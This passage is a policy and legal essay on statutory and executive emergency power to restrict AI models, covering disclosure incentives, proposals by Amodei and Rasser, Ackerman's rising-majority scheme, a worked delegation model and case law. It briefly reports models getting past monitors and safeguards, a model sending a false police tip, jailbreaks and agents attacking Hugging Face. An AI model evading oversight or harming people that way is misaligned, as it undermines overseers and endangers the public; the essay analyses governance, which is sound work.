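Suppose, using invented numbers, that a laboratory finds a jailbreak in its own model and thinks reporting it carries a 30% chance of a three-week shutdown, an expected loss of 0.9 weeks of sales. If it says nothing and somebody else finds the flaw, it expects to be offline for six weeks. The laboratory will report the flaw if it sees a 20% chance of discovery, because the expected loss from silence is then 1.2 weeks, but will keep quiet if it sees a 10% chance, which lowers that loss to 0.6 weeks.

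The record since June does not show companies going silent. According to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026), OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models in September and promised to report more. But the same article cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models got past monitors and safeguards, and that most of the results were not public. Few of those incidents may deserve attention, but the companies choose which ones the public hears about. As CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* explains, no federal law generally requires them to disclose dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. A count of disclosures cannot show how many reports companies have withheld out of fear. Comparing the months before and after June is also hard, because the models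 were becoming more capable and probably producing more incidents.

The government's best reply is that it need not rely on companies to report their own failures. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, told CNBC that officials would not "sit around and wait for the companies", and he discussed ways to verify their claims independently (reported in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*). In the example above, verification raises the chance of discovery and so the expected penalty for staying silent. It helps less with failures that the company itself has missed. In another of Anthropic's cases, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company detected it only in late September and told the police in early October. An official who punished every late report would punish slow detection as well as concealment.

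*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September brief from the AI policy research group GovAI, recommends independent investigations of serious incidents and mandatory reports of near misses. It also recommends trials of a "safe harbor", a promise of lighter treatment for companies that report early and candidly. Broad executive discretion makes that promise less credible. An official who can impose export controls whenever he judges a company uncooperative can promise not to punish candid reporters, but he cannot easily bind himself to that promise, and he cannot bind his successor at all.

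### Control over models and control over speech

People use AI models to write letters to newspapers, summarise political news and draft sermons. An order against a model for its hacking skills stops these uses too. Cato argues that the First Amendment protects much of this activity, and that no statute limits the government to restricting the riskier uses. A president could therefore act against a model he considers "too woke" and cite cybersecurity as the reason. Cato also points to the Federal Trade Commission's plan to pursue AI companies whose products it considers ideologically biased, on the theory that undisclosed bias deceives consumers.

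Defenders of executive discretion can fairly object that this argument would also condemn ordinary safety enforcement. Fire inspectors may close a printing works with dangerous wiring, and few people call that censorship. But the inspector has to identify the hazard, and the same code applies to a newspaper that supports the mayor. Cato's worry is well founded where an order lacks those safeguards, and weaker against a narrow order that blocks working attack code and leaves the rest of the model available. The June order was broader, restricting every use of two models by every foreigner, including harmless uses such as asking for a recipe.

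### Rozenshtein's Unitary Artificial Executive

These objections apply to the presidency as it is now. In his lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025), the law professor who later analysed the June order, argues that AI will also make the presidency more powerful. He describes five ways this could happen.

Rozenshtein's first mechanism is the growth of emergency powers. Courts have usually deferred to presidents in a crisis, but in his account the crises used to end. He argues that AI gives foreign attackers tools that outpace defences, so the threat that justifies the powers may never go away. He imagines an attack on power, finance or water systems, after which the president invokes several emergency statutes and AI begins to monitor all network traffic. The crisis passes in 48 hours, but the monitoring continues. This scenario is a prediction, but more than 40 declared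 national emergencies were already in force when he spoke. That number supports his concern about lasting emergency powers, but it weakens his claim that crises used to end, since many emergencies had evidently persisted for reasons other than AI.

The second risk is perfect enforcement. Governments have never been able to pursue every offence, so officials choose which to pursue, and that leaves room for mercy. Software could find every person who has overstayed a visa and start proceedings against them all. Punishment would then be harsher overall than Congress intended, because Congress set the penalties expecting officials to overlook minor cases. Some of the technology already exists. Clearview AI, whose facial recognition federal and state police use, holds over 60 billion images. The complete system is still a prediction. It would also reduce one kind of arbitrariness, as Rozenshtein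 concedes, since a machine can treat identical cases identically. But the president would still decide which laws to enforce this way and which to leave to case-by-case judgement.

The third concern is information dominance. The First Amendment does not limit how much the government itself may say, and AI makes it easy to tell every citizen something different. In Rozenshtein's example, a scandal breaks in 2027 and the White House floods social media. A parent in Ohio reads that the investigation threatens police funding, while her neighbour, a law student, reads that it violates due process. Rozenshtein cites leaked documents about GoLaxy, a Chinese company whose system monitors millions of posts a day and writes tailored replies, but the use of this technique by an American president is a prediction.

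The fourth mechanism is what the law professor Ashley Deeks calls the "double black box". Nobody can fully explain how the AI reached its decision, and classification keeps the operation secret. Automated defence already exists, and federal systems block more than a billion suspicious connection requests a year. Rozenshtein imagines an automated counterattack, in which a military system detects a foreign probe of the electricity grid at 3:47 in the morning and disrupts the other country's air defences within three minutes. The president learns of it at breakfast, so this mechanism takes power away from Congress without clearly giving it to the president.

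Rozenshtein's fifth mechanism, which he considers the most dramatic, is control inside the government. On the "unitary executive" theory, all executive power belongs to the president, who must therefore be able to direct everyone who exercises it, but no one can supervise nearly three million employees. Rozenshtein thinks that a model trained on a president's speeches, orders and posts could check every memo against his preferences and supply an opinion on questions he has never considered. His real-world example is from early 2025, when the Department of Government Efficiency used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal workers' replies to a mass email about resignation. It later used AI to assess whether their work was essential. Sorting replies falls far short of using a model to direct agencies. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, May 2026) still described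 AI's arrival in the federal workforce as something that would happen "sooner or later".

Rozenshtein has precedents for each step but little evidence yet for the argument as a whole. The fifth mechanism still applies directly to emergency power over AI companies. A cabinet secretary who wants to ban a critic's model now needs lawyers to find a statute and technicians to describe a risk, and any of them can object, delay or resign. If software does most of their work, fewer people can refuse. Rozenshtein suggests that this friction, which supporters of a strong executive see as waste, may be one of the main protections against tyranny.

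He is less sure about remedies. Congress could make emergency declarations expire after 30 or 60 days unless renewed, require agencies to get its approval before deploying very capable AI, and create an independent inspector general for government AI. But a president can veto bills that limit his power, or sign them and interpret them narrowly.

### What should replace discretion

The free-market critics and Heath describe much the same abuse but would replace discretion with quite different things. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* praises the White House Accord, particularly because each company chooses its own auditor without a government licence. If a company breaks a public promise, the Federal Trade Commission can act, and if someone suffers harm, a court can use the audits to decide whether the company was reckless or unlucky. Cato also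 wants the government's own powers defined, so that it is clear who decides whether a company's internal controls are "robust" and whether a good audit protects a company from an export ban.

Heath would probably see the Accord as another example of the problem, because a few large companies settled its terms with the White House. He rejects the choice between regulation and a free market, and asks instead how each set of rules distributes power. He offers no detailed replacement, but he objects that rules are developing outside legislation and public rule-making, where smaller firms and everyone else could at least take part. Cato shares some of this concern and admits that smaller developers had no part in the negotiations.

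Cato's solution also relies on an agency it distrusts. Cato expects the commission to enforce the companies' promises, but it also fears the commission's campaign against biased models. The commission's chairman also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force. A commission lawsuit is still a better safeguard than a letter, because the agency has to state what the company did and support the claim with evidence.

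R Street asks for durable and predictable frameworks but says little about what they should contain. It argues that export controls work only where there is something physical to inspect, which an online model lacks. This is a good argument against sorting users by nationality, but it seems wrong as a claim about government power. Heath's account fits better, since Anthropic's servers were the access point and a single letter was enough to close it within hours.

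### If Congress does nothing

The most serious objection to all these critics is that refusing the executive new powers leaves its old ones in place. Congress had passed no emergency power over AI when the Commerce Department used export law to take two models offline. Officials in a hurry will use whichever statute comes closest, and the poor fit can make the result more arbitrary. In June, officials responded to a worry about hacking with a rule about foreigners, because the statute covered foreigners.

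Opponents might say that an order that stretches a statute is on weak legal ground and invites a lawsuit, which gives the government a reason to keep it short-lived. The June order did end before any judge ruled, but Lutnick gave a different reason for ending it. A company with no product to sell may also give in long before its case is heard.

Their better answer is to cut the old statutes back. Congress could declare that answering a prompt is not an export, restore ordinary judicial review when an export order takes a product away from Americans, and require written reasons within a few days. This would follow from Krikorian's remark that the switch always needed rules, not the model. But it is no longer a case for leaving the law alone, and it makes drafting difficult. A law that limits when officials may switch off a model has to settle whether they may do so while the model is helping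 someone attack a water plant. Few legislators would vote to forbid that entirely, and allowing it under any conditions would give officials a limited emergency power.

The opponents warn whoever drafts the statute that existing powers will remain in force alongside it. Unless the statute is the only lawful way to take a model off the market, an official who cannot meet its conditions can go back to using the export letter.

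## The case for a limited emergency power set by statute

A statute could let officials stop a dangerous AI model while setting when and for how long they may do so, what they must publish and who can overrule them. Supporters of this middle position think officials improvise if they have either no such power or an unlimited one. Officials who lack the power stretch old laws, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026. If their power is unlimited, they can invent a different test for each model, because they never have to decide in advance how much danger justifies stopping one.

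Dario Amodei made the best-known proposal two days before the Commerce Department's letter reached his company, Anthropic. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) compares powerful models to aircraft, which need a safety regulator's approval before they carry passengers. He explains that Anthropic had previously asked only for disclosure rules because nobody knew what the risks would look like, and a law written too soon might have missed the worst of them. By June he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules. He argues that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model, but only over four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three. He also wants protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

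Amodei runs one of the companies that the law would cover, and Anthropic promised substantial money to promote the proposal. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its own dominance. The proposed thresholds count somewhat against that charge, because they would exempt most start-ups. The law would cover only developers that use more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research. Amodei also asked for a stronger government power over his own products than his main competitor, OpenAI, had proposed. OpenAI's plan, published eight days earlier, has an evaluator who cannot block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). But Anthropic most needed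 the protections against favouritism, since the Pentagon had already blacklisted it.

### What would let an official act

In a longer framework published with the essay, Anthropic (2026) offers legislators a set of options rather than a finished bill. One option, "cabined discretion", would stop the agency from acting on its own view of the danger. It could act only if a developer had skipped a required report or evaluation, if the outside evaluator was unqualified, biased or short of time or access, or if the developer's risk assessment or the evaluator's report found a significant risk of catastrophe.

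This option would have blocked the June order, at least on the evening Lutnick sent it. The warning came from Amazon, which was not an appointed evaluator, so the agency would have needed someone independent to confirm the flaw. The option is meant to stop a minister from acting on an alarming demonstration alone. But the developer chooses the evaluator, and a slow or lenient one could leave the agency unable to act during a real attack. Anthropic recognises the danger of "evaluator shopping" and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign them at random in serious cases.

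If a catastrophe is imminent, Anthropic's framework would let the agency impose a temporary remedy that ends after a set period unless a court upholds it. The framework does not specify the length of that period, though a company would much prefer three days to three months.

Martijn Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, would give the judgement to a permanent agency instead. Rasser is a vice president at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness, and a former executive at two AI start-ups. He worries that sudden shutdowns will push customers towards Chinese models. He argues that Congress must create both a credible evaluator, so that officials don't rely on claims nobody has checked, and a legal power to act on its findings, so that they aren't left with "ill-fitting emergency tools".

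Rasser would also match the remedy to the finding:

| What the agency finds | What it can require |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A patch and monitoring |
| Moderate help to people misusing the model | Conditions on release, narrower access and fuller logs |
| A high-risk ability behind safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and a required fix |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order, a classified review and referral to other departments |

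With this scale, the argument about Fable 5 would have been over which stated category the flaw belonged in. Anthropic would have put it in the first row, while David Sacks's account of a bypass to a cyber weapon would put it in the third or fourth. An official who was unsure could have started with the milder remedy. Under the law he used in June, Lutnick could only choose whether to require a licence.

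Acting quickly is harder. Rasser's agency would spend up to 72 hours checking an urgent claim before issuing a temporary order. He says it could work in days, when developers test their own models for months, because it would be checking one reported flaw against results it already held. Those results would come from a 30-day review that he wants to make compulsory before every release. CAISI, the obvious body to build on, has done more than 40 evaluations, but it has only about 30 staff and has had roughly $30 million in total since 2024.

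A three-day review may also be too slow. One that began with the first break-in at Hugging Face in July would have ended at about the time the agents finished their attack. A statute could let the agency immediately cut off a system that is attacking someone, while keeping the 72-hour review for models that are only capable of doing so.

Rasser would put the burden of proof on the government. An order would lapse after 30 days unless the agency had independent confirmation and a written determination. For the June controls, that deadline would have fallen in mid-July, about two weeks after Lutnick withdrew them. An official could therefore avoid giving reasons by withdrawing an order before the deadline, unless the duty to explain continued after the withdrawal.

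### Closing off the export letter

Neither Amodei nor Rasser says what should happen if an official ignores the new statute and uses an old one, but the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) does. It suggests that Congress may need to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. These safeguards would apply to any such restriction "regardless of the authority used". An export letter restricting an AI model would then be subject to the same safeguards as an order under the new law, so officials would gain much less by choosing the letter.

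The think tank is close to the Democratic Party and attacks President Trump throughout its article. It imagines his administration secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election while refusing the Democrats, though there is no evidence that this has happened. It also concedes that the June order may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. An organisation that distrusts the president this much has little partisan reason to propose giving him a new emergency power, so its support for such a power is more persuasive.

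The article leaves Congress the difficult work of drafting how long the restriction would last, what test would have to be met to impose it, and how an override would work. It praises the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act only as early attempts.

### Ackerman's rising majorities

The Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman had worked out a much more detailed timetable two decades earlier, for terrorism. Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, expected attacks like those of 11 September 2001 to recur. He thought that democratic governments would survive them but that frightened legislators would pass permanent restrictions after each one. He would let the government detain suspects on less evidence than usual for a short time, to prevent a second attack and calm the public, and make that power steadily harder to keep:

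1. The president acts alone for at most one week if the legislature is sitting, or two if it is not.
2. A simple majority can then continue the emergency for two or three months.
3. The next two months need 60% of the votes, and the two after that need 70%.
4. Every later extension needs 80%.

The 80% rule would take effect after six or seven months. In the House of Representatives, it would require 348 of 435 votes, so the president's party would almost always need many of its opponents to vote with it. Ackerman expects the prospect of those votes to restrain the president from the start, because he will need the goodwill of people who dislike him. The later votes also help nervous legislators, who can support the emergency in the first week, when opposing it looks unpatriotic, and vote against it four months later without seeming weak.

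A president who needs his opponents' votes also has more reason to hide his mistakes from them. Ackerman would therefore give the opposition a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, and give those committees immediate access to every document. The committees would decide what to publish and would have to brief the other legislators before each vote. After the emergency, an inquiry led by the opposition would report within a year.

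Under this timetable, the June order would have expired on 19 June if Congress was in session and did not vote to extend it. An oversight committee could also have read Amazon's report, and asked whether anyone had tried the same jailbreak on GPT-5.5, without publishing instructions that attackers could use. The committee would have had a right to answers, unlike the four House members who asked Lutnick similar questions.

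Ackerman's rising majorities suit AI less well. He had in mind a national emergency that fades as the public calms down, but a model that helps people make a pathogen is as dangerous in the eighth month as in the first, unless someone fixes it. At the 80% stage, 21 senators friendly to its developer could put it back on sale, and the developer could direct campaign donations to them. By then, though, Congress would have had half a year to pass an ordinary law, and Ackerman wants to make it decide whether to do so. His votes seem best suited to deciding whether the emergency power itself stays available, while a judge is probably better placed to decide whether a particular model should stay offline, because she can ask how the agency treated its rivals.

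South Africa's constitution has a simpler version. A simple majority can approve the first 21 days of an emergency and an extension of up to three months, and each later extension needs 60%. As Ackerman pointed out, the governing party then held 266 of the 400 seats, so it could have renewed an emergency indefinitely on its own.

### The British statute

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, an ordinary statute, sets time limits of this kind. It lets the government make temporary regulations in an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. The definition includes disruption of water, energy and communications, so it could cover an AI system attacking the power grid. Ministers must show that the need is urgent and that existing law may not be enough. They must also declare that the regulations are proportionate and compatible with human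 rights.

Ministers have to put the regulations before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable. The regulations lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them, and Parliament can amend them or end them early. Even approved regulations expire after 30 days. The government can make new ones, but it needs another vote each time.

The British limit on the first stage is about as strict as Ackerman's. The later stages are much looser, because a simple majority is enough every month, however long the emergency lasts. A British government usually has a majority in the House of Commons, so the main effect of the monthly vote is to make the government defend the regulations in public. In the United States, the party opposing the president often controls at least part of Congress, so a simple majority requirement would be a stronger restraint there.

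### Would a determined president obey?

One objection is that written limits restrain only officials who are already inclined to respect them. Ackerman largely agrees that wording alone is weak, writing that "lawyers are cheap" and that a president can always find good ones to stretch a definition of emergency to fit his case. But he argues that definitions work when the president has to keep asking legislators for votes. A weak claim may pass once, in a panic, but it gives doubtful legislators a reason to refuse the second time.

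When an emergency order against an AI model lapses automatically, the company can lawfully switch the model back on, and a president who wants to stop it has to take some new and visible step. If the order has no end date, he can keep the model offline by doing nothing. An end date protects the company only if it is willing to go against the president's wishes. A developer that sells to the government might keep its model offline after a private telephone call, and a time limit on formal orders doesn't apply to unwritten requests.

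A president could also let an order expire and issue an identical one the next morning. To prevent this, Ackerman proposes that if the last extension needed an 80% vote, a new emergency declared soon afterwards would need 80% too, with the threshold falling only gradually. The British Act has no such rule. An AI statute would need one, or at least a requirement that a second order against the same model rest on new evidence.

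### Would officials use a lawful power more often?

Conversely, officials may use the power too readily because it is lawful. An official who could lose in court may hesitate to stretch export law. Under a clear statute, he might restrict a model over every jailbreak, and researchers find them constantly. Ackerman raises this objection himself: "if you build it, they will come". He replies that vague law works only where emergencies are rare, because judges need years after each one to restore the old limits.

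AI in 2026 looks more like the frequent kind, given the June order, the July attack and further incidents in September. Lutnick also went ahead in June despite the doubtful legal basis.

Britain offers some evidence against the objection, but it is only partly reassuring. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 had been law for more than fifteen years when COVID-19 arrived in 2020, and ministers did not use it. They imposed England's first lockdown under a 1984 public health statute, which allowed a much later vote, and the Commons approved the rules more than five weeks after ministers had made them. The government had a respectable legal reason, since the 2004 Act is for cases in which existing law may not be enough. But ministers still relied on a power with weaker safeguards, and an American official with both a limited AI statute and an unreformed export law would face the same choice.

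Rasser's milder remedies would probably increase the number of interventions. An official who would hesitate to shut down a model that millions of people use may readily order a company to keep more detailed logs or restrict access. Many of those orders could be sensible, and a company would rather receive three of them than one shutdown. But they would also attract less attention, so the duty to publish reasons needs to cover small orders as well as emergency ones.

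## When uncertainty justifies delegation: a worked model

Supporters and opponents of executive discretion over AI disagree about how much better officials understand a danger than Congress does, and how far officials' aims differ from Congress's. Economists and political scientists weigh these two factors against each other with a simple model, which Ball and Gao (2023) trace to Bengt Holmström's 1977 work. In the model, a principal hands a decision to an agent who is better informed but has different preferences. The principal can use the agent's knowledge only by granting discretion, which the agent can also use to tilt the decision toward his own preferences.

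Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *Delegating powers*, applied this trade-off to the US Congress. Their article of the same year, *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, compares legislators to a firm that can make a part itself or buy it from a supplier. Congress tends to delegate airline safety, which is technical and brings politicians little credit when it goes well. It writes tax law in detail because tax breaks win the support of organised groups. Emergency power over AI resembles both, since the danger is technical but officials can use the power to help or hurt a particular company.

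### A fixed rule or a free hand

Suppose Congress is writing a law on dangerous AI models, and a scale measures how severe a restriction is. At −3 the government leaves a model alone, at 0 it requires a fix and monitoring, at 2 it limits access to approved users, and at 3 it takes the model off the market. An official could go to 4 by also taking the developer's other models offline. The scale and the numbers based on it are invented.

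The right severity for a given model is θ. When Congress writes the law, it knows only that θ is equally likely to fall anywhere between −3 and 3. The official will know θ when the case arises. The loss from a decision is the square of its distance from θ, so an error of 2 is four times as bad as an error of 1.

If Congress writes one fixed restriction for every case, it should choose 0, the middle of the range. The average loss is then the variance of θ, which measures how widely θ is spread. For a uniform distribution, the variance is the width squared divided by 12, so here it is 36/12 = 3.

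If Congress gives the official discretion, he can fit the restriction to each case. But suppose he has a bias, b, of 1, so that he always imposes a restriction one point harsher than Congress would want. The loss is then b², or 1, in every case, much less than the average loss of 3 without discretion. Congress should prefer discretion whenever b² is below the variance, which in this example means a bias below about 1.7.

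Posner and Vermeule in effect believe that in an emergency the variance is large and the bias modest. But the variance should shrink as people learn about a danger. If experience narrowed θ to between −1 and 1, the variance would fall to 1/3, and an official with the same bias would do worse than a fixed rule. A grant of discretion that made sense when a technology was unfamiliar can therefore become a mistake even if officials behave no worse.

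### Why a ceiling does better

Congress can also let the official choose freely up to a ceiling. With a bias of 1 and a ceiling of 2, there are two kinds of case:

- When θ is below 1, which happens two thirds of the time, the official gets the restriction he wants and the loss is 1.
- When θ is between 1 and 3, he wants to go above 2 but has to stop there. The result is at most one point too harsh or too light, and the average squared error is 1/3.

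The average loss is (2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 7/9, or about 0.78. This is lower than the loss of 1 under the free hand and 3 under the fixed rule.

The ceiling works because it removes discretion only where the official wants the harshest measures. In those cases the right severity averages 2, so 2 is the best single restriction. In milder cases, Congress still benefits from what the official knows. Raising the ceiling to 3 increases the loss to 8/9, and lowering it to 1 increases the loss to 1, which is no better than having no ceiling.

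Congress might hope to do better still by asking the official how dangerous a model is and setting the restriction by a formula. But he would exaggerate the danger to get the result he wanted. As Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, explain, any such formula amounts to a menu of permitted actions from which he picks his favourite. They prove that under these assumptions the best menu is a single ceiling, a result they credit to Holmström and later economists. Applied to the AI example, their formula gives these losses:

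| Official's bias | Fixed rule | Free hand | Best ceiling | Loss with that ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2.22 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 3 |

The row for a bias of 2 is the most relevant to the dispute over AI. A free hand there is worse than a fixed rule, so opponents of broad discretion would be right to refuse it. But a ceiling of 1 beats the fixed rule, so the official should still have some discretion. Ignoring what he knows becomes best only when the bias reaches 3. With a bias of 0.5, the ceiling barely improves on the free hand, so people who trust officials would gain or lose little by accepting it.

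Congress has set limits of this kind before, such as a farm law, cited by Epstein and O'Halloran, that lets an agency set price supports only between 60 and 90 percent of a reference level. But a single range is not always the best limit. *Optimal Defaults, Limited Enforcement and the Regulation of Contracts* (2022) restates the economists Alonso and Matouschek's condition for when it is, which depends on how the official's preferred decision differs from the legislature's across cases. *Random Cap* (2026), which studies ceilings set partly by chance, also treats constant bias as a more restrictive assumption than squared loss. An official who is fair to most companies and harsh to a few does not have a constant bias.

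### Favouritism and caprice

Suppose half of all AI companies have criticised the president. The official is two points too harsh on those companies and exactly right about the rest. His average bias, m, is still 1, but his bias now varies between companies, with variance v = 1. The average loss when he has full discretion is m² + v = 2. Direct calculation gives the same result, since the squared error is 4 for critics and 0 for the others, which averages to 2.

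Congress should still delegate, because 2 is less than 3. But if v rises to 3 while the average bias stays at 1, the loss is 4 and the fixed rule is better. A legislature that looked only at whether officials were too harsh on average would miss this change. An official who is two points too harsh on critics and two points too lenient on friends has an average bias of zero but still produces a loss of 4.

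Armstrong (1995), in *Delegation and Discretion*, similarly concluded that a principal should offer an agent less discretion when the risk that the agent is untrustworthy is greater. This also prevents trustworthy agents from carrying out some policies the principal would have liked.

Erratic decisions can produce the same numbers as favouritism. An official might be two points too harsh whenever he has just seen an alarming demonstration, which is half the time, and right otherwise. His m and v are both 1, and the loss is again 2. Congress cannot distinguish the two officials by the size of their errors, so it has to check whether something about the companies predicts the errors. If criticism of the president does, the official is playing favourites, and if nothing does, he is erratic.

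A ceiling reduces the damage from favouritism without making the treatment equal. With a ceiling of 2, the average loss in the example with the critics falls from 2 to about 1.3. But the critics still lose 2.5 each on average, against less than 0.1 for everyone else. A ceiling also doesn't help when the official leaves a friend's dangerous model alone. For that, Congress would need a floor, such as a duty to act against any model that fails a published test. *Random Cap* suggests that a robust limit may need both an upper and a lower bound.

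Congress could also adjust the official's discretion based on what it knows about him. In Jain and Roy's model, once a ceiling is in place, the most valuable information is that the conflict of interest is large, because it shows when to take discretion away. Their examples are a company's regional manager and a government spending agency. For AI, an equivalent rule might require an official to pass a case to someone else if his department is in a contract dispute with the developer, since such a dispute is much easier to verify than a motive.

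### Acting before the review

So far the official has known the truth when he acts. In an emergency he often has only a warning, and a review that could check it will take time. Let q be the chance that the danger is real, H the harm from each day without action, and C the cost of each day under a mistaken order. Waiting has an expected cost of qH a day, and acting first has an expected cost of (1 − q)C. Acting first is better when

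qH > (1 − q)C, or equivalently q > C/(H + C).

If H is 10 and C is 1 (also invented numbers), the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. An official who thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is helping attackers should act, because the expected loss is 2 a day from waiting and 0.8 from acting. At 5% he should wait, because the expected loss is 0.5 from waiting and 0.95 from acting. An official can be right to act on a warning that is probably false when a day of inaction would be much worse than a day of unnecessary shutdown.

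The length of the review cancels out of this calculation only if a mistaken order lasts exactly as long as the wait would have. Suppose a check takes three days, as in Rasser's proposal, but a mistaken order issued without a check would last 18 days, as long as the June shutdown. If the danger is real, acting first prevents three days of harm, a benefit of 30. If it isn't, the order causes a loss of 18. The threshold rises from 9% to 37.5%, so an official who puts the chance of real danger at 20% should now wait for the check. Supporters of quick action therefore have a strong interest in quick review, because ending mistaken orders sooner lowers the threshold for acting on weak evidence.

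The official's own incentives favour acting, because he doesn't lose the company's sales and voters may blame him for an attack. If he counts only a tenth of the company's loss, he will act whenever the chance of an attack is above about 1%. A reviewer who asked only whether he sincerely believed the danger outweighed the cost would have to approve the order.

### What the model leaves out

Under squared loss, a restriction that is one point too light is no worse than one that is one point too harsh, but a dangerous AI system may cause catastrophic harm. If errors of lightness count ten times as much, the ceiling of 2 loses about 1.28, more than unlimited discretion does, because it prevents the official from taking the most dangerous models off the market. The best ceiling rises to about 2.7, where the loss is 0.85. Fear of catastrophe is therefore a reason to let officials use very severe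 measures, but even with this weighting, some limit is slightly better than none.

Irreversible harm also affects when to act. If attackers copy a model's weights during a three-day check, no later order can retrieve them. If we raise the harm from waiting to 300 and assume that a mistaken order now lasts only three days, the threshold for action falls to about 1%. But an official can always imagine a larger disaster, and a large enough estimate of the harm would justify an order on almost any rumour. Someone other than the official therefore needs to examine the harm estimate as well as the probability.

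The model also assumes that the executive knows θ, although officials depend on companies for much of what they know about AI. If the official's estimate of θ has an error variance of 2 and he treats it as exact, his loss rises from 1 to 3, and the advantage over a fixed rule disappears.

Some economists argue that the right limits on officials would push them to learn more by running tests. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier models in which the principal forbids the action that looks best before anyone investigates, so the agent has to find out which of the riskier actions is right. In AI policy, the forbidden action might be an order for more monitoring, which an official can issue without learning whether the model is dangerous. But in the paper's own model, forbidding the action that looks best beforehand does not help the principal,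 because that action is sometimes correct. On this evidence, a ban on mild remedies for AI would be hard to justify.

An official may also manufacture an emergency, either by exaggerating a danger, which leaves the true θ unchanged, or by neglecting precautions, which makes the danger worse. Exaggeration helps him only if the law limits him to acting in an emergency, since otherwise he needs no excuse to act. *Delegation with Endogenous States*, by Gerardi, Maestri and Monzon, studies a problem similar to neglect, in which the agent's hidden effort affects which situation arises. For example, an agency that can order a shutdown might spend less on monitoring models beforehand.

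Finally, a statute outlasts the official Congress had in mind. Suppose the current president has a bias of 1, the next will have a bias of 3, and each will use the power equally often. The free hand produces a loss of 1 under the current president and 9 under the next, an average of 5. Congress should refuse to grant it permanently, although it would be right to grant it to the current president alone.

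### Do legislators give less to their opponents?

The model predicts that legislators will delegate less to a president whose aims differ from theirs. Epstein and O'Halloran tested this on 257 major US laws passed between 1947 and 1992. For each law, they calculated the share of main provisions that gave the executive discretion, then reduced it according to how many of 14 kinds of constraint the law contained, such as time limits, spending limits and appeals. Scores could range from 0, meaning no discretion, to 1, meaning that every main provision delegated power and the law contained no constraints. A law that delegated power in half its main provisions and contained seven kinds of constraint would score 0.25.

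The average discretion score was only 0.18. Congress gave about 0.04 less, roughly a fifth of the average, when the president's party did not control both chambers. It gave more discretion on complex subjects, measured by how many hearings the relevant committees held. Defence and foreign policy laws were prominent among those with the highest scores. Both results fit the model, in which less bias and more uncertainty favour delegation.

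The pattern has large exceptions. Congress gave President Nixon unusually wide discretion in his first term even though his opponents controlled it, and gave President Carter little even though his own party controlled it. The score also weights every provision equally, so one letting the president seize an industry counts the same as one letting him choose the date of a report. Divided government may also change which laws pass, which would affect the comparison even if legislators trusted every president equally.

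Bolton and Thrower (2015) measure discretion by the money Congress gives each agency, adjusted for the spending limits in committee reports, rather than by counting provisions. They find that Congress gives agencies more discretion when it is ideologically aligned with the president. Postell (2023), summarising the wider literature, adds that a divided government tends to delegate to officers insulated from the president, and a unified one to officers who answer to politicians. For AI, this suggests that a hostile Congress might be more willing to give a shutdown power to an independent commission than to the Commerce Secretary.

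These studies show that legislators take account of the current president, but they don't show that legislators allow enough for later ones. For example, Congress passed the laws now most relevant to AI, the Defense Production Act in 1950, IEEPA in 1977 and the Export Control Reform Act in 2018, when the president's own party controlled both chambers. The Democrats who gave Truman the Defense Production Act's powers could not have known that a Republican administration would threaten to use them against Anthropic 76 years later.

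## Whether courts restrain emergency and national-security powers

When legislators grant a power with one president in mind, judges have to deal with how later presidents use it. A company that challenges an order against its AI model must eventually show that the order is unlawful, but it also needs a judge to suspend the order in the meantime, before its customers leave. American courts deciding on a suspension ask whether the company is likely to win, whether it faces harm that a later victory could not repair, and whether the balance of hardship and the public interest favour it. National security can outweigh a good legal argument at that stage, so a company may spend months under an order that turns out to be unlawful.

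### How much power Congress may give away

The broadest argument against such an order is that Congress had no right to delegate the power at all. The modern test for delegation comes from *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928). A tariff law let the president adjust import duties to equalise production costs at home and abroad, and President Coolidge raised the duty on barium dioxide from four cents a pound to six. An importer objected that only Congress could do that. The Supreme Court upheld the law because Congress had given the president an "intelligible principle" to follow.

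In 1935 the Court struck down two parts of a Depression-era recovery law that lacked such a principle. The provision in *Panama Refining v. Ryan* let the president ban interstate shipments of oil produced above state quotas but gave him no guidance on when to do so. The provision in *Schechter Poultry v. United States* let him turn "codes of fair competition", often drafted by trade groups for their own industries, into binding law. The White House would create a similar arrangement if it made the promises in its September Accord with six AI companies binding on the whole industry.

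In *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, decided in June 2025, challengers asked the Supreme Court to strike down a federal statute for delegating too much legislative power, which it had not done for ninety years. The statute told the Federal Communications Commission to collect "sufficient" money from telecommunications companies to subsidise phone and internet service. The challengers called this an unlimited power to tax. The Court upheld the scheme by six to three, reasoning that "sufficient" sets a maximum as well as a minimum, because the commission may not raise more than the programme needs.

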